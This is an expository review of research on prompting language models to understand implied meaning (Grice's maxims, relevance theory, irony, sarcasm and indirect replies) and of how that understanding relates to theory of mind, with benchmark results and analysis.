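# Prompting Language Models to Understand Implied Meaning, and the Limits on Tasks About What Others Know

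## What implied meaning and modelling other minds involve

Pragmatics is the ability to work out what a speaker means on a particular occasion, as opposed to what the words mean in general. Suppose Lena asks Omar whether he is coming to her party tonight, and he answers, "I have an exam at eight tomorrow morning." His words state a fact about an exam, but Lena will take them as a refusal, and Omar expects her to. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, constantly receive remarks like Omar's, and they sometimes make literal errors, taking the words at face value when the speaker meant something else. Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by changing models' instructions. How far that can work depends partly on what Lena has to do to understand Omar, especially whether she has to reason about his mind.

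### Saying and implying

The literal meaning of Omar's answer comes from its words and grammar, once Lena knows what "I" and "tomorrow" refer to. The refusal is an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying and the listener has to infer. Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, introduced the term in lectures at Harvard in 1967, and his paper *Logic and Conversation* (1975) set out the account that most later work starts from.

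Grice treated conversation as a joint undertaking in which each participant expects the other's remarks to serve a purpose both have accepted. He called this expectation the cooperative principle and grouped more specific expectations, the maxims, under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, just as someone helping to mend a car hands over four screws when the job needs four. Under Quality, speakers try to tell the truth, so they avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Under Relation, the only maxim is to be relevant, though Grice found the questions behind this short wording "exceedingly difficult". Under Manner, which concerns phrasing, speakers should be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

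The maxims matter most when a remark seems to break one. Taken at face value, Omar's answer breaks the maxim of Relation, because Lena asked about a party and he told her about an exam. But she has no reason to think he has stopped cooperating, and his remark is relevant if he believes the exam will keep him at home. He knows that she can see this, and he does nothing to stop her from thinking it, so he has conveyed that he is not coming. To work this out, Lena uses the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the setting, her background knowledge about exams and sleep, and the assumption that Omar has all of this available too and knows that she does. Grice required only that such an argument exist, so that someone could work out the implicature. Listeners need not recite the argument to themselves, and they normally grasp the implicature in an instant.

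Speakers can also break a maxim openly, expecting the listener to notice. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and attendance. The teacher must know more and realise that the reader wants it, so the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy. Irony openly breaks the maxim of Quality. When a man whose friend has just betrayed his secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend", everyone present takes him to mean the opposite. An indirect request has the grammatical form of a different act, such as a question. A diner who asks whether you can pass the salt would be puzzled by a plain "yes".

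Scalar implicature rests on Quantity. "Some" is literally true even when "all" is true, but a listener who hears that some students passed usually concludes that not all did, because a speaker who could have said "all" would have. Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, illustrate how this inference depends on the preceding question. The reply that some passed clearly means that not all did when the question was "Did all students pass the exam?", but it can leave the matter open when the question was "Did any students pass the exam?"

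A speaker can cancel an implicature but not a literal meaning. Omar can add "but I'll come for an hour" and withdraw the refusal without contradicting himself, but he cannot add "but I have no exam". Similarly, one can say that some students passed and that in fact all of them did, but not that some passed and that in fact none did. Context can also cancel an implicature. If Lena knows that Omar always goes out before an exam to calm his nerves, his answer does not imply a refusal. Grice concluded from this that what a speaker says may be true while what the speaker implicates is false. A listener can therefore miss an implicature or read one into a remark that carries none.

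### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, intentions and other mental states to oneself and others, and to reason with them. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978, and much of the research since has used some version of one story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The test question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

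The right answer is the basket. Leslie (2000), one of the psychologists who devised this version of the test, explains that a correct prediction has to take account of both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is, which Ann has made false. The belief has to be false because if Ann had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by reporting where the marble is, without thinking about Sally.

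"Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question because it concerns one person's belief about the world. "Where does Ann think Sally will look?" is second-order, and each further mind adds an order. The effective order, which is the number of distinct events needed to work out the successive layers of belief, can differ from the number of minds. Children typically pass first-order false-belief tests between the ages of three and five and get better at second-order ones between five and six, according to *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020).

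Stories of this sort test only part of how people reason about other minds. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into two steps. The first is deciding whether, and how deeply, to model another mind, and the second is inferring correctly what that mind contains. Asking where Sally will look almost settles the first step. Omar's answer gives Lena no such help, so she has to notice for herself that his knowledge and intentions might matter.

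### Whether implicature requires mind-reading

Grice's theory links understanding implied meaning to modelling other minds, because it explains what a speaker means in terms of what the speaker intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of an oncoming driver who flashes her headlights at night. She intends you to believe that your lights are off, to recognise that intention, and to treat that recognition as part of your reason for the belief. If you understand her this way, you have formed a nested thought, namely a belief about what she intends you to believe.

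In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, Sperber and Wilson, who also developed relevance theory as a successor to Grice's account, go further. They hold that interpretation is mind-reading from beginning to end, though they attribute it to a specialised mental mechanism rather than general reasoning. They argue that words alone convey far too little of what a speaker means. For example, a teacher asks a student whether he has handed in his essay, and he replies that he has had a lot to do recently. The teacher can't get "no" just by decoding that sentence. He could mean too many things to list, so she needs some idea of what he could be trying to convey before she can choose among them.

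Some psychologists classify understanding non-literal communication as part of theory of mind. Beaudoin and colleagues sorted 220 tests of young children's theory of mind into seven categories: beliefs, knowledge, intentions, desires, emotions, percepts and the understanding of non-literal communication. This classification is convenient for surveying tests, but it is poor evidence of how the abilities relate. Bosco, Tirassa and Gabbatore (2018), in *Why Pragmatics and Theory of Mind Do Not (Completely) Overlap*, give the example of Strange Stories, a widely used test of advanced theory of mind. In one item, a mother has cooked her daughter's favourite meal, gets no thanks for it, and says crossly, "That is what I call politeness!" The person taking the test must say whether this is true and why she said it. A good answer requires skill with language as well as insight into the mother's annoyance.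 Researchers who measure theory of mind with questions about irony are therefore almost certain to find that it correlates with understanding irony.

On the opposing view, learned conventions account for much of implied meaning. One version holds that listeners take "some" to mean "not all" by default and drop the "not all" only when the context rules it out. Another holds that the grammar inserts a silent "only", so that "some" means "only some". Neither version requires the listener to model the speaker. The philosophers Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone went further in 2015 and argued that linguistic rules govern most, perhaps all, of what Grice had counted as pragmatic. Bosco and colleagues point to a task in which a child hears that some of the pictures on a book cover are birds, and the answer doesn't seem to depend on anyone's beliefs. A follower of Grice would reply that it does, because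 the step from "she did not say all" to "not all" holds only if the speaker knows the facts, as *The Cost of the Epistemic Step* explains.

Sperber and Wilson object that default rules produce too many implicatures, and that no code could cover remarks whose meaning depends on the occasion. This is persuasive for Omar's sentence, which has no fixed association with parties, but it doesn't show that Lena must model his mind. She may reach the right answer just from knowing that people with early exams tend to stay in. The case for mind-reading in every implicature is therefore much weaker than the case against a pure code, which is strong.

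Experiments with people suggest that listeners have more than one way of working out implied meaning. Katsos and Kissine (2025), in *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models of pragmatic*, review a series in which a speaker asks for "the card with pears" but can see only three of the four cards on display. One of those three shows pears with another fruit, and the fourth, visible only to the listener, shows nothing but pears. A listener who applies only the maxim of Quantity hands over the pears-only card, while one who considers the speaker's view picks the card with both fruits. Children aged five to seven, all of whom had passed the Sally and Ann test, overwhelmingly chose the pears-only card. Adults mostly considered the speaker's view, but did not in 20 to 25% of their responses. In one experiment, adults succeeded 93% of the time when they only had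 to notice which of two identical cards the speaker could see, and 75% of the time when they had to combine that with the implicature. In a pilot where the speaker typed polite requests in a live chat, virtually all adults took the speaker's view into account.

So people can have a theory of mind without using it. The card task is limited evidence in this dispute, though, because it measures only whether listeners used the speaker's *knowledge*. Listeners who ignored that knowledge may still have thought of the speaker as intending to be informative.

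People take shortcuts even with irony, which looks like the strongest case for mind-reading. Katsos and Kissine describe an experiment in which participants judged how the recipient of a voicemail would understand it. A student who could not follow most of the questions in her final exam left a friend a voicemail saying it had gone smoothly. The friend did not know how the exam had gone and had every reason to believe her. Participants under time pressure still tended to judge the message ironic, relying on what they themselves knew.

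Correlations between the two abilities are just as inconsistent. Bosco and colleagues compare two studies of people with schizophrenia. In one, theory of mind correlated with understanding irony but not metaphor, and the other found the reverse. *Pragmatic comprehension and inferential ability* (Gabbatore, Hilviu and colleagues, 2025) controlled for age, intelligence and executive functions such as working memory, and found that inferential ability still predicted how well people understood communicative acts, while theory of mind did not predict understanding of any of the acts tested. Bambini and Lecce (2025), in *At the heart of human communication*, report that brain imaging supports the connection better, and conclude that the strength of the connection varies with age, the task and the kind of implied meaning.

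The order of belief involved may explain some of that variation. *The Understanding of Scalar Implicatures in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports the argument that understanding "some" requires at most a first-order thought, about what one person does or does not know. Bosco and colleagues discuss a proposal that irony requires a second-order thought, because the listener must consider what the speaker believes about the listener's beliefs. If many implicatures require little or no modelling of the speaker, an aid could improve their interpretation without improving reasoning about beliefs.

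### Prompts and scores

A prompt is the text that a language model receives as input. A prompting intervention changes that text but not the model's parameters, the numerical values set during training. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) separates such methods from those that add other techniques, such as fine-tuning, which changes the parameters through further training. When a new prompt raises a score, the wording either brought out something the model could already do or supplied part of the solution, and it is often hard to tell which.

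A direct prompt would give the model Lena's question and Omar's reply and ask for only the answer to whether Omar is coming. A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question, such as three other indirect replies with their correct interpretations, and may include worked reasoning. A prompt that explains Grice's maxims and also asks for reasoning differs from a direct prompt in two ways, so it has to outperform an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt to show that the maxims help.

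Many tests present possible interpretations as multiple-choice options. For Omar's reply, the options might be that he is not coming, that he is only telling Lena his timetable, that he is coming, and that he wants her help with revision. The score is the share of items on which the model picks the intended reading, and random guessing among four options would score about 25%. If researchers also count how often the model picks the timetable, they can tell literal errors from other mistakes. Chen and colleagues note that this format minimises subjective judgement but makes real comprehension hard to establish, because only the final choice counts. In some stricter tests of belief reasoning, a story counts as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly.

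## Prompts that give the model a theory of conversation

A theory prompt names or summarises a theory of conversation, such as Grice's maxims, and instructs the model to reason with it. The idea came from experiments on indirect answers to yes/no questions, like Omar's.

### Early results on yes/no replies

In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2023) tested models on 600 short English exchanges, a set now usually called LUDWIG. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he answers, "I have to work." The researchers wrote out each exchange twice, once ending "which means no" and once ending "which means yes", and marked a model correct if it gave the sensible version the higher probability. They couldn't see the probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they asked those models to answer "yes" or "no" instead. Guessing would score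 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

Without examples, models that had only learned to predict text scored about 60% at best. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, raised scores substantially, but only when each training example came with its own instruction. Given five solved examples, a model from Cohere scored 65.1% before this tuning and 75.4% after.

Prompting raised some scores further. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 71.2% with no examples, 79.7% with five solved examples and 83.6% when those examples included written reasoning. GPT-4 went from 81.8% to 82.0% and then 86.5%, level with the human average. But for the older text-davinci-001, the written reasoning lowered the score from 74.5% to 67.3%. When Ruis and colleagues gave two of the models examples with random labels, accuracy did not fall, so the examples without reasoning had probably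 just shown the models the expected form of answer and may have taught them very little about implicature.

*Is the Pope Catholic?* (Kim, Taylor and Kang, 2023) puts Grice's argument into the reasoning itself. In one of its two solved examples, Esther asks Juan whether he is going to Paul's party, and he says he has to work late. The reasoning follows the same steps as Lena's about Omar, includes the background knowledge that work usually takes precedence over parties, and concludes that Juan means no.

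With this prompt, text-davinci-003 got 87% of the LUDWIG items right, compared with 71% with solved examples alone and 63% with no examples. On 492 items from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, the scores were 91%, 77% and 68%. The BIG-bench items are probably easier because, as Ruis and colleagues point out, the people who compiled them removed any they found ambiguous.

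Kim and colleagues did not test worked reasoning without Grice's maxims, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the maxims from that of the reasoning. The nearest comparison is with Ruis and colleagues, who used worked reasoning with the same model on the same test and got 83.6%. Judging by the answers it produced, their reasoning just spelled out what the speaker must be implying. The two studies used different numbers of examples and scored answers differently, but the gap of three or four points suggests that ordinary worked reasoning could have achieved most of what the Gricean version did. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

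### Replacing solved examples with a summary

Solved examples have to resemble the task, which makes them awkward to reuse. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave models a summary of either Grice's theory or relevance theory instead of examples.

Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory replaces the maxims with a single expectation of relevance. A remark is more relevant the more it affects what the listener thinks, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Speaking to someone invites them to presume that the remark is worth that effort and is as relevant as the speaker's abilities and priorities allow. Omar's remark about the exam hardly affects what Lena thinks if she takes it only as a fact about his schedule. Taking it as a refusal answers her question for little extra effort, so she should prefer that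 reading.

The test was PragMega, a set of multiple-choice questions. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) had used it to compare seven models with 374 people. A typical item has a story of one to three sentences, a remark by one of the characters, and a question about what the character meant or why they said it. One option is the intended reading, one is the literal reading, and the rest are distractors, such as an answer that only shares words with the story. Sato and colleagues used the questions on polite deceits, indirect requests, irony, openly broken maxims and metaphor, and left out the other two phenomena, jokes and story coherence.

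That gave Sato and colleagues 520 questions, but probably only about 104 different ones. Hu and colleagues presented every item with its options in five different orders, and the number of questions Sato and colleagues report for each phenomenon is a multiple of five. If the 520 questions do repeat each item five times, a model that gets one more item right in all five orders, instead of in none, gains about one point.

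Sato and colleagues compared a direct prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and a prompt for each theory, all without solved examples. The Gricean prompt summarised the cooperative principle and the maxims, then explained that a listener who notices a mismatch between the literal words and a maxim infers that the speaker means "something more or different". The relevance prompt described interpretation as a balance of effects against effort. Each theory prompt also had a short version that told the model to think in line with the theory without explaining it.

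| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Gricean summary | Relevance summary | Grice named only | Relevance named only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 87.7 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 77.9 | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| phi-4 | 78.1 | 77.5 | 87.7 | 86.7 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.7 | 69.6 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 61.2 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
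| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 | 59.2 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 62.3 |

*Accuracy on the 520 PragMega questions, in per cent, from Sato and colleagues.*

The Gricean summary beat both baselines in all six models. The largest gain was 9.6 points, for phi-4 over the direct prompt, and the smallest was 3.5 points, for Llama. The relevance summary did about as well in most models but did not help Llama. Reasoning alone can't explain these gains, because the chain-of-thought prompt clearly beat the direct prompt only in GPT-4o. Prompt length and answer length are not good explanations either, since neither correlated much with accuracy.

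Naming a theory without explaining it typically raised the larger models' scores by one to three points and slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. If the 520 questions really are 104 items, a gain that small could come from one to three of them. The sampling setting also means a model can answer the same question differently on another run. The gains from the full summaries are much more reliable, although even 9.6 points amounts to only about ten items.

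Newer models have less room to improve. Cao, Korhonen and Liu found in *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual test that reuses PragMega items, that Gemini-3.5-Flash averages 97.5% on those items with a direct prompt. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), which adapts part of PragMega into Slovene, closed models already had perfect scores on some tasks. Small open models can still improve. Qwen3-8B, for instance, scored 73% on PragMega in 2026. But in the experiments by Sato and colleagues, the two smallest models gained the least from the Gricean summary.

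### One item under two prompts

In one PragMega item, Samantha tells her father that her fiancé, John, is an innocent person. Her father replies, "Undoubtedly, as innocent as a saint." The question is why he said this. The intended answer is that he thinks Samantha has the wrong idea of her fiancé. The other options are that he is impressed with John's innocence, that he thinks John is a saint, and that he thinks John is too religious.

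GPT-4o got this wrong with both the direct and the chain-of-thought prompt. The mistake is easy to make because "undoubtedly" expresses agreement and the father agrees in two of the options. Thinking step by step does not help much if the model treats the agreement as sincere at every step.

The Gricean prompt gives the model maxims to check the father's words against. His literal claim is that John is as innocent as a saint. That is more than he needs to say to agree, which appears to violate the maxim of Quantity, and he can hardly have evidence for it, which appears to violate the maxim of Quality. If he is still cooperating, he must have had a reason to exaggerate, and a likely one is that he finds Samantha's description naive. GPT-4o chose the right answer with this prompt.

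But the theory alone doesn't determine what the father means. A fond father might exaggerate because he admires John, and nothing in the story rules that out. Grice's account provides a reason to doubt the literal reading, but interpreting the remark also requires knowledge of fathers, fiancés and sarcastic praise. GPT-4o also got this item right when the prompt only named Grice's theory or relevance theory, so the summary wasn't necessary here.

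### Which kinds of implied meaning improved

Scores on irony improved most overall. Irony was the only phenomenon where the Gricean summary beat both baselines in every model, exceeding the better one by an average of 11 points. Llama scored 47% with the direct prompt, 51% with chain-of-thought, and 70% with the Gricean summary. Most of GPT-4o's gain came from chain-of-thought, which raised its score from 69% to 86%, while the Gricean summary brought it to 92%.

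On remarks that openly break Grice's maxims, adding a summary of the maxims to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 78% with chain-of-thought to 89%, and GPT-4o mini's from 56% with the direct prompt to 68%. The two smallest models did slightly worse with the summary than with the direct prompt. They may have been able to repeat the maxims but not to tell which one a remark had broken, though Sato and colleagues did not test this. Scores on indirect requests improved in five of the six models, and scores on metaphors improved less.

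Accuracy on polite deceits showed no consistent trend. The Gricean summary raised phi-4 from 88% to 93% and left GPT-4o at 97%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 82% to 72% and Llama from 77% to 66%. In one item, Henry stops watching television and picks up a textbook shortly before his mother comes in. When she asks what he has been doing, he says, "Reading." The right answer is that he doesn't want to get into trouble for not studying.

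A theory of implicature might mislead a model here because Henry wants his mother to take his reply literally. He isn't implying anything, and his plan fails if she looks for a hidden message. The Gricean prompt describes how listeners recover a meaning that the speaker wants them to find, whereas this question is about a motive that the speaker is hiding. To answer it, a model has to track what Henry knows, what his mother doesn't know, and what he wants her to believe.

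These results are weak evidence that theory prompts stop working when a task requires reasoning about minds. Irony gained most, and Hu and colleagues note that researchers have long thought irony depends on taking another person's perspective. Deceits had the least room for improvement in several models. Sato and colleagues also found that deceits were the most common kind of item that GPT-4o solved only with the two Gricean prompts.

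### Whether the theory's content does the work

A theory prompt could raise scores for reasons unrelated to the theory. It might help because it sounds authoritative, or any structured instruction might work equally well. After reviewers raised these possibilities, Sato and colleagues tested eight more prompts on the same models.

Three of the prompts told the model to think in line with an unrelated theory: X-bar theory (which concerns the structure of phrases), computational complexity theory or graph theory. All three scored below the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt with every model. A general planning prompt, which told the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out, had mixed effects and reached 86.9% with GPT-4o.

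The other four used two theories the researchers made up. Under "Majoritarian Consensus Pragmatics", a remark means whatever most people take it to mean. Under "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", the meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are standing, so anything said within 50 centimetres is a command and anything said from more than three metres away is a monologue. Each theory had a full version and a short version that gave only its name.

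None of the eight beat either full theory prompt in any model, though in Llama one came within a tenth of a point of the relevance summary. Among the short prompts, however, naming the invented distance theory beat naming Grice's in GPT-4o mini, phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, and in GPT-4o it scored 90.0% against 90.2% for Grice. No model can have learned a theory that does not exist, so the small gain from naming a theory is poor evidence that the name calls up knowledge of that theory. The word "pragmatic" in the invented name may have been enough of a hint.

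Explaining Grice's theory, rather than merely naming it, raised scores in all six models, while explaining the distance theory lowered them in five of the six. The contrast was sharpest in phi-4, where the explanation raised the score from 79.6% to 87.7% for Grice's theory and lowered it from 80.4% to 67.8% for the distance theory. So the models were using the content of the summaries, even when it was nonsense.

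It is still unclear which part of the summary the models needed. Grice's theory and relevance theory explain implied meaning in different ways, yet their summaries had nearly the same effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and phi-4. Both summaries include the point that a speaker may mean something other than the literal words. That point is useful by itself on these questions, because the option labelled literal is always wrong. A model could improve just by choosing literal readings less often, and PragMega would not lower its score for rejecting the literal reading of a sincere remark. The experiment also needed a prompt that warned against literal readings without any theory, and some items in which the speaker meant exactly what they said.

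In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a comparison close to the first of these, but by training models rather than prompting them. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B on reasoning that compared each remark with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. They trained another on reasoning that followed general advice to use the context and not rely on literal meaning alone. On PragMega, the untrained model scored 73.4%, the version with general advice 77.5% and the version with comparisons 80.5%. With standard errors of about three points, the difference between the two trained versions is uncertain, but the three versions of Qwen3-14B ranked in the same order on all four tests. In both models, the general advice accounted for more than half of the improvement on PragMega. So the content of a theory probably adds something, but less than the gap between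 a theory prompt and a direct prompt would suggest.

### A variant for sarcasm

*Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2025) combines several theories with a step in which the model reviews its own analysis. The first prompt asks the model to summarise a conversation, compare what the speaker implies with what the speaker thinks, and decide whether the speaker is pretending to have some attitude. This last question comes from the pretence theory of irony, which holds that an ironic speaker pretends to have an attitude they do not hold. The second prompt returns that analysis and asks about the implicature, the speaker's assumptions and intent, the tone, any pretence, and the difference between literal and implied meaning. The model then reconsiders its analysis and decides whether the speaker is being sarcastic.

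Unlike the PragMega items, the two tests here include sincere remarks, so a model that always rejects the literal reading will make mistakes. On a set of tweets from a 2018 competition, GPT-4o scored 86.7% with this method, compared with 64.0% for a direct prompt, 58.9% for chain-of-thought and 74.0% for the best competing prompt. On MUStARD, a set of television and film dialogue, it scored 79.4%, compared with 67.2% for the direct prompt, 58.1% for chain-of-thought and 70.7% for the best competing prompt.

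The gains did not carry over to every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 75.1% with a direct prompt to 81.5% on the tweets, slightly below the 82.3% a competing prompt reached, and fell from 74.8% to 72.6% on MUStARD. LLaMA-3-8B improved from 49.4% to 78.2% on the tweets but fell from 54.6% to 53.5% on MUStARD. Lee and colleagues took the scores for the other prompts from an earlier paper whose code was not public, so some of the differences may come from how the two groups ran their tests.

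They also did not test the review step without the pragmatic questions, so it is hard to say what the theories contributed. Their own example raises some doubt that the theories helped. A tweet mocks people who post pictures from their cars on snowy commutes while telling others to "stay safe", and ends "Oh, the #irony!" In both rounds the model found no pretence in the speaker's attitude, which counts against irony under the pretence theory. The model still called the tweet sarcastic, and the hashtag may have helped it do so.

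## Prompts that guide or constrain an interpretation

A theory prompt describes how conversation works in general. Another approach is to identify the mistakes models make and write instructions against them. A model can take a remark too literally, or it can read more into the remark than the speaker meant, for example by taking Omar's answer about the exam as a sign that he dislikes Lena. An instruction that reduces one kind of error could easily increase the other.

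### One question in different situations

In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) built a test that keeps a question's wording the same and changes only the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a plain enquiry on its own. When a stern father asks his daughter, who is playing a game, it means that she should stop and do her homework. When a panicked student asks her classmates, it means that she hasn't finished hers. Each item has one question, one context and five possible meanings. One meaning is the plain enquiry and each of the others fits a particular context, so the wording alone isn't enough to identify the right answer.

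GPT-4o wrote most of this material. It expanded 30 questions into 300 and wrote the contexts and the meaning each context was supposed to convey. Arai and Ren then showed the items to 62 people and kept only those on which at least four out of five agreed, which left 819. The meaning that people chose counts as correct, whether or not it matches the one GPT-4o wrote.

The models tended to over-read, sometimes by attributing bad intent. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." At other times the models made too much of a detail. In another item, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People thought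 the parent wanted the volume down, but a model took the expression as a sign of regret and chose an apology for not considering the child's love for music.

The apology is a defensible answer, because in a one-sentence scene a reader can expect the writer to have mentioned the sheepish expression for a reason. Arai and Ren acknowledge that in some cases like this, GPT-4o wrote the context to convey the over-read meaning. In those cases, the model has found an intended clue, but one that most people would not rely on.

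### Instructions against over-reading

Arai and Ren tested four additions to a basic prompt. The conservative prompt tells the model not to infer anything from a detail unless it is clearly relevant to asking the question. The charitable prompt tells it to be generous and not to assume malice without support from the context. The stepwise prompt gives the model a procedure without mentioning either error. The model works out what the question would mean without context, then considers whether and how the context changes that meaning, and only then chooses. In the groceries example, the question alone sounds like an offer, and the younger sibling's struggle is a good reason to make one, so nothing requires a harsher reading. The combined prompt contains all three sets of instructions.

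On the full set of 819 items, these prompts raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 41% to 73% and GPT-5-mini's from 71% to 81%, just below GPT-4o's 82%. Larger models' accuracy hardly changed. The stepwise prompt helped more than the conservative and charitable ones, which helped about equally. This suggests that the small models needed help using the context at all, more than they needed warnings about particular errors. Arai and Ren report only overall accuracy, not how often each error occurred, so it is unclear whether the warnings worked as intended.

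GPT-5-nano's starting score looks too low. In a separate test, with three solved examples in the prompt, it scored 45% on the 400 hardest items, and it should not do worse on a set that adds 419 easier ones. The basic prompt may have lowered its score for another reason, perhaps its strict output format. GPT-5-mini's gain of ten points is probably a better estimate of how much the instructions can help.

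Those 400 items are a hard subset that Arai and Ren deliberately chose because people and GPT-4o tended to disagree on them. The meaning people chose matched the one GPT-4o had written only 27% of the time. With solved examples but none of the four additions, twelve models scored between 45% and 67% on this subset, while people averaged about 88%. Asking for a written justification before the answer changed most scores by two points or less, though GPT-5-mini gained six and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost three. The human average is high partly because Arai and Ren included only items on which at least four out of five annotators agreed. If the average comes from the same annotators, it can't be below 80%.

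Arai and Ren report two different scores for GPT-4o on the hard subset. They give 76% in their introduction, where they call it the best model, but 62% in their results, where OpenAI's o3 and two Claude models score higher. The lower figure is more credible because it fits their discussion of the other models. A score of 62% also means that GPT-4o, when answering, often rejected meanings it had written itself, since it would have scored 27% if it had always chosen them.

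### Literal errors and over-reading

Other tests find that models are too literal. In *VakyArth* (2026), a test in Indian languages, four models chose the literal option in 59.1% of their wrong answers, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. *Mind the Motions* (2025), which asks models to explain people's body language, found the opposite. Models invented meanings for movements that had no particular meaning in context far more often than they overlooked real ones. Smaller models also tended to recognise that a movement meant something but explain it wrongly. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026), which combines indirect requests with pictures, documents both overly literal readings and invented meanings.

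These results are compatible because a test can only detect errors that its questions make possible. In PragMega, the literal option is always wrong, so the test reveals little about whether models infer an implied meaning where there is none.

### Asking about the speaker's mind

Cao and colleagues tested prompts that ask about the speaker instead of warning against an error. They used 1,886 items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. Each language has 165 short constructed stories based on PragMega, 718 yes/no exchanges based on LUDWIG, and 60 extended dialogues from a sitcom (*The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese).

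Eight models answered every item with a direct prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and a theory-of-mind prompt. With the last two, the model first writes its reasoning without answering, then sees the question again with that reasoning attached and picks an option. The theory-of-mind prompt asks for reasoning about what the speaker really intends, thinks or feels. Cao and colleagues disabled or minimised the built-in reasoning of the models that have it, so that it would interfere less with the comparison. The scores therefore show what a prompt adds to models that otherwise do little or no reasoning before they answer.

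| Model | English, direct | Chain-of-thought | Theory-of-mind | Chinese, direct | Chain-of-thought | Theory-of-mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 93.5 | −0.1 | −1.6 | 92.9 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2 | +1.7 | +3.7 | 86.2 | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2 | +2.5 | +3.4 | 75.3 | +0.4 | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.8 | +0.6 | +3.8 | 54.3 | +3.2 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 62.3 | −3.1 | +4.9 |
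| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | −1.2 | +1.3 | 59.1 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.0 | +4.9 | +4.3 | 41.9 | +5.3 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.1 | −1.3 | +2.7 | 36.3 | +2.1 | −1.0 |

*Accuracy with a direct prompt, in per cent, and the change in points with each reasoning prompt, averaged over eleven tasks. Calculated from Cao and colleagues.*

The theory-of-mind prompt added about two points on average and the chain-of-thought prompt about half a point. Llama-3-8B gained the most, but Gemini-3.5-Flash, the best model, lost a little under both prompts in both languages.

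The wording of the prompts also affected the scores. Cao and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt, and the best theory-of-mind version asked what the speaker thinks, wants or intends "beyond the literal meaning of what is said". It averaged 68.5%, while the other two averaged 66.8% each and the direct prompts averaged 65.1%. About half of its advantage over the direct prompts may therefore come from the hint that the literal meaning is not the answer.

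All eight models did worse on the extended dialogues. On humour, irony and openly broken maxims, which appear in both formats, average accuracy with a direct prompt fell from 65% on the constructed stories to 50% on the sitcom dialogues in English, and from 61% to 48% in Chinese. Native speakers did better than the models' average on the dialogues, scoring 77% in English and 83% in Chinese. Gemini-3.5-Flash fell from 99% to 87% in English but still scored above the native speakers' average. Memorization may have helped, because Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and shortened the context but otherwise kept the scripts' wording.

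Theory-of-mind prompts raised accuracy on the extended dialogues by 4.6 points, recovering about a third of that drop. Longer exchanges spread the clues to what a speaker wants over several turns, and asking about the speaker may help a model collect them. But the gain on the extended dialogues was not reliably larger than the gains on the other items. Chain-of-thought helped most on the yes/no replies, where it added 4.5 points.

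### Avoiding the literal reading and finding the intended one

In one of the constructed stories, Mary tells her husband, "Our kids are pieces of taffy." She means that they always stick together. Two of the wrong options involve actual sweets. A model that treats the remark as figurative can reject those two, but it still has to choose whether Mary means that the children stick together, argue too much or need to go on a diet. Choosing correctly requires linking the stickiness of taffy to how the children behave.

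The errors in these stories show the same difference. In English, the literal share of errors fell from 79% to 73% with the theory-of-mind prompt and rose slightly, to 80%, with chain-of-thought. These are shares of the wrong answers only. Combined with accuracy, they imply that literal errors fell from roughly 21 to 17 in every 100 answers under the theory-of-mind prompt, while other errors rose by almost one, so some of the answers that stopped being literal were probably still wrong. In the extended dialogues, both kinds of error became less common.

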